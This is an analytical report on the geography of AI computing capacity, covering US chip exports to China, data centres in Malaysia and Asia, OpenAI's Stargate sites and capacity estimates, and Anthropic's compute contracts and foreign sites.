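The United States loosened those rules in December 2025, when President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200. This chip has the same peak speed as the H100 and more than six times that of the H20. McGuire warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 counts as one H100e, so three million would have provided more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

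Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and routed the chips through the United States to collect a 25 percent tariff. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). But in July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

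By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which began to let in small numbers of H200s in August under import licenses granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In practice that meant Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electrical power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

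Nvidia stopped shipping licensed AI chips to China in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of this generation's licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25 and planned no more sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

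According to the same report, about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval. They would have more than seven times Horinger's capacity. They would need about 880 MW of IT power, based on the figure of nearly 1.5 kW per H100 in Epoch's data, since an H200 draws as much power as an H100.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the $2.4 billion in sales would cover 80,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's testimony rules out large deliveries before mid-July. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high. Reuters also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, which fits the sales figure much better.

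McGuire thought that China's earlier refusal to import H20s was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That now looks less likely, because Washington has since offered a much better chip and Beijing still blocked most imports of it while Chinese developers were short of computing power. In July, for example, the developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers so it could serve its existing ones. Protecting the market for Chinese chips seems a better explanation. Whatever the motive, the Chinese government has itself kept a large amount of computing capacity out of the country.

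### Smuggled chips and foreign parts

Smuggled chips have added more to China's computing power than their number suggests. Nvidia legally delivered a million chips in 2024, which would equal about 150,000 H100s if all were H20s. The estimated 100,000 chips smuggled that year were A100s and H100s, so they could have added up to two-thirds to the legal supply of computing power. The true share was probably well below that, because Blablová and Rahman estimate that only tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, and some of the legal chips were more powerful than the H20.

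Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) mentions an investigation into a company suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips into China. The company is apparently Megaspeed, a Singapore data center business that Nvidia supplies. Smugglers can present a shipment as equipment for a Southeast Asian data center and then send it on. BIS cited this risk when it brought back license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries in November.

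Many of Huawei's chips also contain foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the 910C found processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC made nearly three million Ascend processors that US rules barred it from making. Huawei obtained them through other companies.

Memory is now the tighter limit. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working, and Chinese companies make little of it. Epoch expects about 510,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 to use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Sites such as Ulanqab, which seem to use only Chinese chips, therefore depend partly on foreign supplies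 that are running out.

### Nusajaya and Kempas

Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, had more than 40 data centers running or under construction in April 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Singapore had restricted new data centers because it was short of land and power, and Johor could offer both within a few kilometers of Singapore's network connections.

Malaysia's largest AI site is at Nusajaya Tech Park. DayOne, the Singapore-based company that runs it, was the international arm of the Chinese data center company GDS before becoming a separate business. Builders started clearing land in June 2023. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the campus at 473 MW and 584,000 H100 equivalents. In early November it ranked fifth in the world by IT power on Epoch's list and was the only site in the top five outside the United States. Meta's Prometheus has since passed it.

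If the estimate is right, this campus has a little under 2 percent of the world's AI compute and 1.7 times as much as the five Chinese sites combined, with about half as much power.

About half of Nusajaya's capacity, however, is assumed. In Epoch's latest overhead images of the campus, from spring 2026, four of its ten buildings looked nearly complete. Epoch assumed they would take three months to finish and three more to fill, and counted them as running from October 2. Without them, Nusajaya has 240 MW and 282,000 H100e, still more than twice Ulanqab's capacity.

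DayOne's own figures also raise the possibility that the October buildings opened later than Epoch assumed. DayOne's *Our Markets* lists a combined 478 MW for Nusajaya and the company's second Johor campus, Kempas. Epoch estimates nearly that much at Nusajaya alone, even after excluding three older buildings that it doesn't count as AI capacity. DayOne's page covers only buildings with an environmental certificate and may be out of date, so it doesn't disprove Epoch's estimate.

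DayOne began developing its Kempas campus in 2024 and says the site is meant to support hyperscalers. In June 2026, the company agreed to buy another 65 acres in Johor, according to Baxtel's *DayOne to Acquire 65-Acre Johor Land Parcel from Malaysia's Paragon Globe* (2026).

### Chinese tenants on Malaysian soil

Epoch lists no chip owner or user for Nusajaya. ByteDance is the best-documented Chinese tenant elsewhere in Johor. DC Byte's *Market Spotlight SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) shows that it has had a data center in the state for several years, and Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* places it at Sedenak Tech Park. Microsoft also has data centers in Johor, so a large campus there is not necessarily run or used by a Chinese company.

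Chinese developers have a strong reason to rent in Malaysia. Until November 2026, US rules stopped Chinese companies from owning advanced American chips but let them rent the same chips. A developer that could get only H20s or Ascends at home could rent B300s in Johor, each with about 16 times the computing power of an H20. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company both owned and operated. He counted this as a success for export controls, but a rented cluster is just as useful to a developer as one it owns while the lease lasts.

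Suppose that ByteDance rents Nvidia chips in Johor from a cloud company based in Singapore. At least four governments then have some hold over the arrangement:

- Malaysia can regulate the building, cut its power or seize the chips.
- Singapore can regulate the company that owns them.
- China can give orders to ByteDance, including about data it stores abroad.
- The United States can set conditions on the chips themselves, because its export rules follow American technology wherever it goes.

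The US rule of November 2026 makes such leases much harder. Its license threshold for Chinese customers is only about 760 H100e, equivalent to 300 B300s or just over four racks. Operators that already have such customers must get a license by about mid-February 2027. BIS says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the next day, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

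As with Mistral's chips in France, Washington's influence comes mainly from its control over future chip supplies. A company that intends to stay in the business has little choice but to comply, though one that has already bought all the chips it wants might be tempted not to.

If Washington refuses the licenses, Malaysia would probably keep its capacity, but China would lose the use of it. AI computing is scarce enough that other tenants should quickly rent a cluster with B300s. American companies are exempt from the rule, which also gives them an advantage in Johor's next round of growth. Johor could continue to host just as much capacity, but mostly for American users.

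Chinese developers could lose a lot of computing capacity. If they were renting half of Nusajaya, which nobody has shown, they would lose more than twice the capacity of Ulanqab. Huawei would need about four months of production to replace the lost capacity.

### India

India had about 1,500 MW of data centers of all kinds in 2025, up from 375 MW in 2020, according to Construction World's *India Data Centre Capacity Expands to 1500 MW*. Most of that capacity runs ordinary software. The government has arranged for 14 companies to rent out about 38,000 AI chips to startups and researchers at a subsidized 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. If all the chips were H100s, they would have less than 4 percent of Abilene's capacity.

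Google plans to build a 1 GW site at Visakhapatnam, on the east coast, equal to two-thirds of India's total capacity in 2025. Its partners are AdaniConneX, a joint venture of the Adani group, and the telecom company Bharti Airtel. Blackridge Research's *List of Top 5 Upcoming Data Centers in India 2026* lists the campus as planned for 2026 to 2030.

One gigawatt of IT power would provide 840,000 H100e at the 840 H100e per megawatt of Google's Omaha campus, and more with newer chips. Google would presumably own the chips and use many of them itself, as it does elsewhere, so the governments of India and the United States would have the strongest claims.

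Reliance Industries, India's largest private company, has a plan of similar size at Jamnagar, on the west coast. Blackridge lists it at 1 GW, while Multibagg AI reports about 3 GW for a campus there by Reliance's subsidiary Jio. The most specific project at Jamnagar, a 168 MW AI data center that Meta and Reliance announced in June 2026, is much smaller. Baxi describes it as India's most significant recent announcement.

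In February 2026, Tata Consultancy Services, part of the Tata group, said OpenAI would be the first customer of its new data center business, starting with 100 MW and possibly growing to 1 GW. If the first stage used chips like those at Abilene, it would provide about 120,000 H100e, several times what the public program offers.

Announced projects in India now total several times the country's existing capacity. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* lists power, transmission lines, permits and water as the conditions for building them. India ranked fifth of ten countries in the Carnegie model, so none of these conditions looks prohibitive for a single 100 MW site. A gigawatt at one site is harder, and no Indian site has yet reached that capacity.

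### Japan and South Korea

Japan's largest projects are further along than India's. Blackridge Research's *Top 5 Largest Data Center Projects in Japan* lists two as under construction: a campus of up to 1 GW at Tsukuba, north-east of Tokyo, and SoftBank's site at Tomakomai, in Hokkaido. SoftBank plans to start Tomakomai at 50 MW and expand it to more than 300 MW, all from renewable power. Goodman, the Australian property group developing the Tsukuba campus, builds for whoever rents the space, so much of the campus may not be used for AI.

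SoftBank is OpenAI's main partner in Japan as well as in the American Stargate program. In 2025 SoftBank bought a former Sharp display factory at Sakai, near Osaka, for 100 billion yen, partly for its work with OpenAI. RCR Wireless' *Five key things to know about AI infra investments in Japan* puts the site's planned capacity at 150 MW at first and more than 400 MW later.

A smaller amount of advanced hardware should already be running in Japan. The telecom company KDDI planned to open a data center in Sakai with Nvidia's GB200 racks in early 2026, and SoftBank planned to start renting out the same type of rack in October, according to Spheron, which also rents out chips. These services are for Japanese businesses and researchers, and there is no sign that a frontier developer has reserved a large share.

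Developers in Japan are going to regions farther from Tokyo, partly because of waits of more than five years for grid connections around the city. In August 2026, Japanese and American companies were planning a site of up to 500 MW at Akita, in the north-west of the main island. The UAE's sovereign fund Mubadala was discussing an investment, according to Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 30* (2026). If it invests, an Emirati fund will own part of a site out of Iran's reach, as with MGX's campus near Paris.

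South Korea's largest plan is still the 3 GW proposal that put the country fourth in TRG's ranking. OpenAI's plans there are much smaller. In October 2025 it signed preliminary deals with Samsung and SK, and the presidential office said the first two data centers would start at about 20 MW, enough for roughly 24,000 H100e, a little more than the first stage of Stargate UK.

| Project | Announced size | Latest reported state |
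|---|---|---|
| Google, Visakhapatnam, India | 1 GW | Planned for 2026–2030 |
| Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 1 to 3 GW | Announced |
| Meta and Reliance, Jamnagar, India | 168 MW | Announced in June 2026 |
| OpenAI and Tata, India | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | Announced in February 2026 |
| Goodman, Tsukuba, Japan | Up to 1 GW | Under construction |
| SoftBank, Tomakomai, Japan | 50 MW, later more than 300 MW | Under construction |
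| SoftBank, Sakai, Japan | 150 MW, later more than 400 MW | Factory bought in 2025 for conversion |
| Akita, Japan | Up to 500 MW | Planned; investors in talks |
| OpenAI with Samsung and SK, South Korea | About 20 MW at first | Preliminary agreements in October 2025 |

The same Korean agreements covered memory chips for Stargate, which probably matter more to OpenAI than 20 MW of computing. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, including the memory in Huawei's 910C. South Korea therefore influences how many AI chips other countries can install, even though it hosts few itself.

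## OpenAI: from one cloud supplier to Stargate sites in several countries

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total computing power over several years, but not where that capacity is. Public sources give the location of about a quarter of the capacity it probably uses now, and that quarter is all in the United States. OpenAI or its partners have announced projects in six other countries, but as of early December 2026, no one had reported that OpenAI was running chips at any of them.

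### Capacity from 2023 to 2026

| End of year | Power disclosed by OpenAI (GW) | Epoch AI's estimate (H100e) | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | 386,000 | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | 1,743,000 | 917 |

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026) reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, disclosed the 2025 capacity figure in January 2026, along with the company's revenue. Annualized revenue was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, or about $10 billion per gigawatt of capacity in each year.

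Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert gigawatts of power capacity into chip counts. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch assumes that the mix of chips it added each year matched Nvidia's sales, after about three months for installation. If H100s made up 60 percent of that year's sales by power, Epoch counts 60 of every 100 new megawatts as H100s. Computing capacity per megawatt rose by more than three-quarters in two years because Nvidia's newer chips are more efficient.

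Epoch thinks there is a 90 percent chance that OpenAI's figures are IT power. If they are facility power, the total for 2025 falls to just over 1 million H100e.

A second estimate of OpenAI's total capacity comes from its cloud spending, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. At the rental prices of the time, that spending implies 506,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million a year later. The two methods nearly agree for 2025 but not for 2024, so OpenAI's growth during 2025 is less certain than its capacity at the end of that year. Its capacity grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by the first method and 3.2-fold by the second.

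OpenAI has not published a total for 2026. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year, and OpenAI's spending plans support them. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on compute in 2025 for an average of about 1.25 GW, or $13 billion per gigawatt. Its president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At the same price, that would pay for an average of 3.8 GW. OpenAI would reach that average if its capacity grew steadily from 1.9 GW at the start of the year to about 5.8 GW at the end. The year-end capacity would probably be equivalent to around 7 million H100e.

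### Microsoft and the other cloud suppliers

In its early years OpenAI rented nearly all its computing power from Microsoft. Its suppliers still own virtually all the chips it uses. Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, calls Microsoft's compute and Nvidia's chips "foundational" to the company's growth and lists Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank as other partners. Epoch AI considers Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave the most important of the companies renting chips to OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI also signed a contract with Google in 2025, but Friar does not list Google, so the contract may be small.

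Microsoft is still a large supplier. In October 2025 it signed a $250 billion agreement with OpenAI, which SemiAnalysis estimates at about 7 GW in total. That is more than OpenAI's entire capacity today and seven times that of Stargate UAE. Most of the sites are not publicly known. Microsoft has installed or plans to install AI chips in Norway, Portugal, Sweden and the UAE, so some of the 7 GW could be outside the United States.

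OpenAI's disclosed power capacity probably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Azure cloud customers. Epoch estimates that including them could raise the total by up to about 25 percent. OpenAI used to receive 20 percent of the revenue from these services, but it has received none since the companies renegotiated in April 2026. There is now less reason to count this capacity as OpenAI's, though a country that hosts it still hosts OpenAI's models.

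Amazon became OpenAI's supplier and a major investor in it at the same time. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). All three also supply OpenAI with chips, cloud services or data centers, so they are partly financing their own sales. Amazon's contract covers 2 GW, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*.

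OpenAI's newest contract is with TensorWave, a Las Vegas cloud company that uses only AMD's chips. Dina (2026) reports in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the company will provide OpenAI with 457 MW at several unnamed US sites for six years. The first capacity is due in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. TensorWave raised $350 million in June, but it would need about $17 billion if its sites cost as much per megawatt as Epoch estimates for Stargate's New Mexico campus. Nearly all of that would still have to come from lenders or new investors.

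### Who pays for Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture led by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati fund MGX (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Expands Stargate With Five New Data Centers Across the US*). Its goal was 10 GW of capacity in the United States by 2029. Five more sites, added in September 2025, brought planned capacity to nearly 7 GW.

According to Data Center Frontier's *Scaling Stargate* (2025), OpenAI oversaw the AI capacity and Oracle led infrastructure development. Oracle and SoftBank were to arrange the financing and own the chips, and OpenAI would pay to use them. OpenAI therefore did not have to supply or raise the $500 billion alone.

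The Stargate name has since broadened. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) calls it a catchall brand for all of OpenAI's data center plans, so readers can infer little from a site's name about who paid for it.

OpenAI's capacity claims also need careful reading. Fortune reported in November 2025 that the company had committed roughly $1.4 trillion to 30 GW. But in a later memo, OpenAI told investors only that it had identified "over 8 gigawatts" and was planning 30 GW by 2030 (Kim, *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*). A person familiar with the plans told Kim that another 14 GW was in sight, which would still leave 8 GW to find.

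In April 2026, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* announced that the company had passed its 10 GW goal three years early, adding more than 3 GW in 90 days. Bloomberg reports that these figures refer to signed contracts. At the time, Abilene was the only Stargate campus with chips running, and at most half of its planned 1.2 GW was operating.

OpenAI's spending plans have changed quickly too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, compares a public target from February with a private presentation from July. Both run to 2030, but the July figure includes "infrastructure" and the February one may not, so some of the increase may come from a broader definition.

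If OpenAI spends $50 billion in 2026, the July plan leaves about $800 billion for the next four years, or $200 billion a year. OpenAI expects revenue of roughly $36 billion this year and $350 billion in 2030. It could cover most of this spending itself only if revenue grows about that fast. Stan points out that OpenAI's projected cash losses fell even as planned compute spending rose, because partners, who also take on much of the risk, finance much of the construction.

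ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) attributes the smaller plans for the Abilene site to financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts. It also mentions disputes between the partners over control and ownership.

### The American campuses

OpenAI had seven Stargate campuses under way in the United States by April 2026, and it announced two much larger projects in the summer. The first seven rows below draw mainly on Epoch AI.

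| Campus | Planned facility power (GW) | Builder or developer | Chip owner | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Crusoe | Oracle | Operating, probably in full |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | Vantage | Oracle | Under construction; no chips running in July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Under construction; no chips running in June 2026 |
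| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | SB Energy | SoftBank | Under construction; first building was due by October 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Vantage | Oracle | Foundation work in February 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Related Digital | Oracle | Foundation work in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Less than 0.3 | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Some land cleared by February 2026 |
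| Pike County, Ohio | About 10 | SB Energy | Not disclosed | Lease signed in August 2026; first 0.8 GW due in 2028 |
| Camellia, Effingham County, Georgia | 3.2 | OpenAI | Not disclosed | Planned; first phase due in 2028 |

The Abilene campus accounts for 5 percent of the total of about 22.8 GW. OpenAI has already trained a frontier model, GPT-5.5, there.

The New Mexico campus, also called Project Jupiter, is the largest of the original seven. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100e at the end of 2028, almost three times what OpenAI used worldwide at the end of 2025. The estimated cost is $66 billion, including chips. In June 2026, satellite images showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs. A permit gives the end of 2027 as the completion date for stormwater-related work, and Epoch added a year to that date because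 of the state of the site. Fuel cells with up to 2.45 GW of capacity are to power the campus, so it will not have to wait for a grid connection of that size.

The six unfinished campuses could still be delayed or scaled back. Lordstown has banned future data centers, and the Michigan site faces local opposition. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that 40 to 50 percent of US data centers planned for 2026 face delays.

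#### Pike County

OpenAI's largest project is on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant in southern Ohio. In August 2026, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 GW of IT power there for 20 years from SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank (OpenAI, 2026). News reports call it a 10 GW campus because the project also involves at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure. The first 800 MW can mostly use existing power lines. The rest needs new power plants and transmission lines, and SB Energy expects construction to last until 2032.

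With chips like those planned for New Mexico, the first 800 MW would provide about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

SB Energy will own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will pay only for finished capacity. Nvidia, whose chips the site will use, is taking on an unusual share of the risk. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 GW. If OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia would reportedly cover a loss in value of up to $105 billion, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026).

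Because of these guarantees, the campus is more likely to be built than to be used entirely by OpenAI. Another tenant could take over, as Microsoft did at Narvik, without changing which country hosts the capacity. The US government has more control here than at most sites because the Department of Energy controls part of the land.

#### Camellia

OpenAI plans to develop its own campus in Effingham County, Georgia, with four buildings on 1,400 acres, according to w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026). Georgia Power, the local utility, is to provide the electricity in stages from 2028 to 2032, according to the Russian technology site IXBT.com. OpenAI announced the campus six weeks after Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the Ohio deal in June as completing the company's turn from building to renting.

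County leaders value the project at $20 billion, or about $6 million per megawatt. Epoch estimates $38 million per megawatt of IT power for New Mexico, so the county's figure almost certainly excludes the chips. OpenAI could own the buildings and still rent the hardware.

Camellia still needs permits, and OpenAI wrote that there was "significant work ahead". If OpenAI builds it, the company will control the power and cooling at one of its sites for the first time, which would reduce its dependence on suppliers.

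### Agreements outside the United States

OpenAI owns none of the foreign sites connected with its name. It is a planned tenant at some and so far only a partner at others.

| Country | Announced size | State in late 2026 | OpenAI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 1 GW | Buildings for the first 200 MW finished; no reports of chips running | Planned tenant; share not disclosed |
| India | 100 MW, possibly 1 GW | Announced | Planned tenant, as Tata's first customer |
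| South Korea | About 20 MW at first | Preliminary agreements | Named partner of Samsung and SK |
| Japan | 150 MW, later more than 400 MW | SoftBank bought a factory at Sakai for conversion | Named partner; no known reservation |
| United Kingdom | 8,000 chips (about 17 MW), later up to 31,000 (about 65 MW) | Paused since April 2026 | Planned tenant |
| Norway | 230 MW, possibly 290 MW more | Under construction, with Microsoft as customer | None; OpenAI did not sign for its planned share |

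The list may miss some preliminary agreements, which companies often announce without a size or a date. ServerNews counted the UAE and South Korean projects as going ahead as of July 2026, but the first stage of the South Korean project is tiny. The UAE is the only foreign country on the list with finished buildings meant for OpenAI.

Because OpenAI planned to rent in Britain and Norway, it could withdraw without selling a building or finding another use for chips it owned. Host governments therefore have less leverage over OpenAI than the size of a campus suggests, at least until it has signed a long lease and moved its work there. The 20-year lease in Ohio is a much stronger commitment than anything OpenAI is known to have signed abroad.

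OpenAI also has financial ties to the UAE. MGX helped launch Stargate in the United States, and in November 2026 regional funds were reportedly discussing a share in a new $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. At about the same time, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. A large investor could press OpenAI to use more of the Abu Dhabi campus, although there is no public evidence of such a condition.

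### The share outside the United States

None of OpenAI's operating capacity is known to be abroad, but most of it is in places that outsiders cannot identify. The two large sites it is known or thought to use are Abilene, with 824 MW of IT power, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus near Atlanta, with 636 MW, according to Epoch AI. If OpenAI uses all of both and has 5.8 GW in total, then:

Known US share = (824 + 636) ÷ 5,800 ≈ 25 percent

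The other 75 percent is spread over data centers that Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others run. One can estimate how much of it is abroad by assuming that these companies place OpenAI's work in the same countries as the world's AI compute in general, leaving out China. The United States has between 75 and 90 percent of the world total and China about 5 percent, so all other countries have between 5 and 20 percent. Without China, that is between 5 and 21 percent of the remaining 95. The result is:

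Low estimate = 75% × 5% ≈ 4 percent

High estimate = 75% × 21% ≈ 16 percent

The true figure is probably in the lower half of this range and could be close to zero. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI. Neither data protection laws nor distance from users gives OpenAI much reason to do that work abroad. But Microsoft may use part of the Atlanta campus itself, which would make the unidentified part larger.

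Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including that capacity would raise the foreign share, because Azure serves many countries from local data centers. If that capacity equals a quarter of OpenAI's own and half of it is abroad, the foreign share becomes 13 to 23 percent. The figure of half is only an illustration, since Microsoft has not published how much of this capacity is abroad.

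The share of announced capacity is easier to calculate. The nine American campuses total 22.8 GW. Excluding Norway, a narrow count of foreign plans includes 1 GW in the UAE and the first stages in India (0.1 GW) and South Korea (0.02 GW). A broad count, also without Norway, includes India's possible expansion to 1 GW, 0.4 GW at Sakai and the paused British project at its full size.

Narrow count = 1.12 ÷ (22.8 + 1.12) ≈ 5 percent

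Broad count = 2.49 ÷ (22.8 + 2.49) ≈ 10 percent

Some of the foreign figures may be IT power, while the American ones are facility power, so the true shares could be slightly higher. Uncertainty about two projects affects the shares much more. If OpenAI rents only half of Stargate UAE, the narrow count falls below 3 percent. If Pike County never gets beyond its first 800 MW, or about 1 GW of facility power, the two shares rise to about 8 and 15 percent.

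Both counts leave out cloud contracts without named sites, and the Microsoft contract, at an estimated 7 GW, is large enough to change the result. If all of that capacity is in the United States, the foreign share in the narrow count drops to about 4 percent. If Microsoft puts a fifth of it abroad, the share rises to about 8 percent. That fifth would be 1.4 GW, more than all the foreign projects in the narrow count combined.

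## Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

OpenAI's main American competitors have not published how much power their chips use. Outsiders estimate it from leaked memos, satellite images and, since October 2026, Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. Nearly all the capacity they have located is in the United States. Microsoft and Anthropic have the firmest plans for large sites abroad, and Google has the most capacity that outsiders can't locate.

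### Anthropic's capacity

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e in December 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about 70 percent of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year. According to Epoch AI, about 500,000 of the H100e were at Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, and Anthropic rented the rest from Amazon and Google elsewhere.

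*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 77 percent from the second. At the $13 billion per gigawatt that OpenAI paid in 2025, a full year of spending at that rate would cover about 3 GW. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that another $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September, which would cover an average of 5.4 GW at the same price. Steady growth between the two would give Anthropic 4 to 5 GW at the end of 2026, a little less than the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expect.

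This estimate is rough. Anthropic paid extra for some of its capacity, which would make the true figure lower, but Amazon's and Google's chips may cost less per gigawatt than the Nvidia chips OpenAI mostly rents, which would make it higher.

### Anthropic's contracts

On October 26, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company needs before selling shares to the public. By the November 10 amendment, its purchase and lease obligations had reached $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. Press reports in October gave much lower totals. The original filing left the overall figure blank, and its separate measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains.

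The minimum payments to the three cloud companies in the table below are from Sean. The SpaceX and direct lease figures are from Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. News reports made three smaller contracts public. NTB's *Bloomberg*, a Norwegian agency story, covers the contract with Nscale. Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal* covers the one with the cloud company Lambda, and Stanciuc's (2026) *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* covers the one with Volta.

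| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Period | Known locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | Mostly not public |
| Amazon | At least 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | New Carlisle, Indiana; others mostly not public |
| Microsoft | At least 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | Not public |
| SpaceX | Up to 120.5 | Through 2029, but either side can cancel from early 2027 | Memphis, Tennessee |
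| Chips leased directly | 125.2 | Five years | Partly New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana |
| Nscale | 45 | Six years | West Virginia (about 460 MW) |
| Lambda | 35 | Not public | Texas |
| Volta | 10 | Six years | Norway |

The three cloud contracts make up 31 percent of the total. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Anthropic can cancel any part of the Microsoft contract that Microsoft has not yet delivered. These terms tie Anthropic to the three companies more than to any particular country, since each company could supply some of the capacity from abroad.

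Anthropic has also begun assembling its own data centers through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partner companies find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic leases the chips. The first one opened in 2026. Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to chips later, according to Global Data Center Hub. By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, and had spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year.

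The main partner is Fluidstack, a data center and cloud company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes five Fluidstack data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power, and more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips for Anthropic to lease. Even at the efficiency of Google's older campus in Omaha, 1.43 GW would provide 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic used worldwide at the end of 2025.

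A special-purpose financing company will legally own these TPUs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arrange about $36 billion of debt for this company, which buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, backs much of that debt in case Anthropic stops paying, and Google backs the loans for the buildings in case Fluidstack stops paying. If Anthropic ran short of money, Google would therefore have a strong interest in finding another user for the sites, which would still be in the United States.

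### Anthropic's sites in Norway and Canada

Anthropic has at least two dedicated sites planned abroad. Volta's first project is a hydropowered campus at Tydal, in central Norway, which it leases from a bitcoin miner. *JPMorgan leads a $5B debt package for Volta's AI data centre buildout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the bank was still gauging lenders' interest in the $5 billion package. *Gigantkontrakt for KI-datasenter* (NTB, 2026) reports that the American customer, whom the site's owner did not name at the time, would use Tydal to sell AI services to Europe. This makes Tydal mainly a site for inference.

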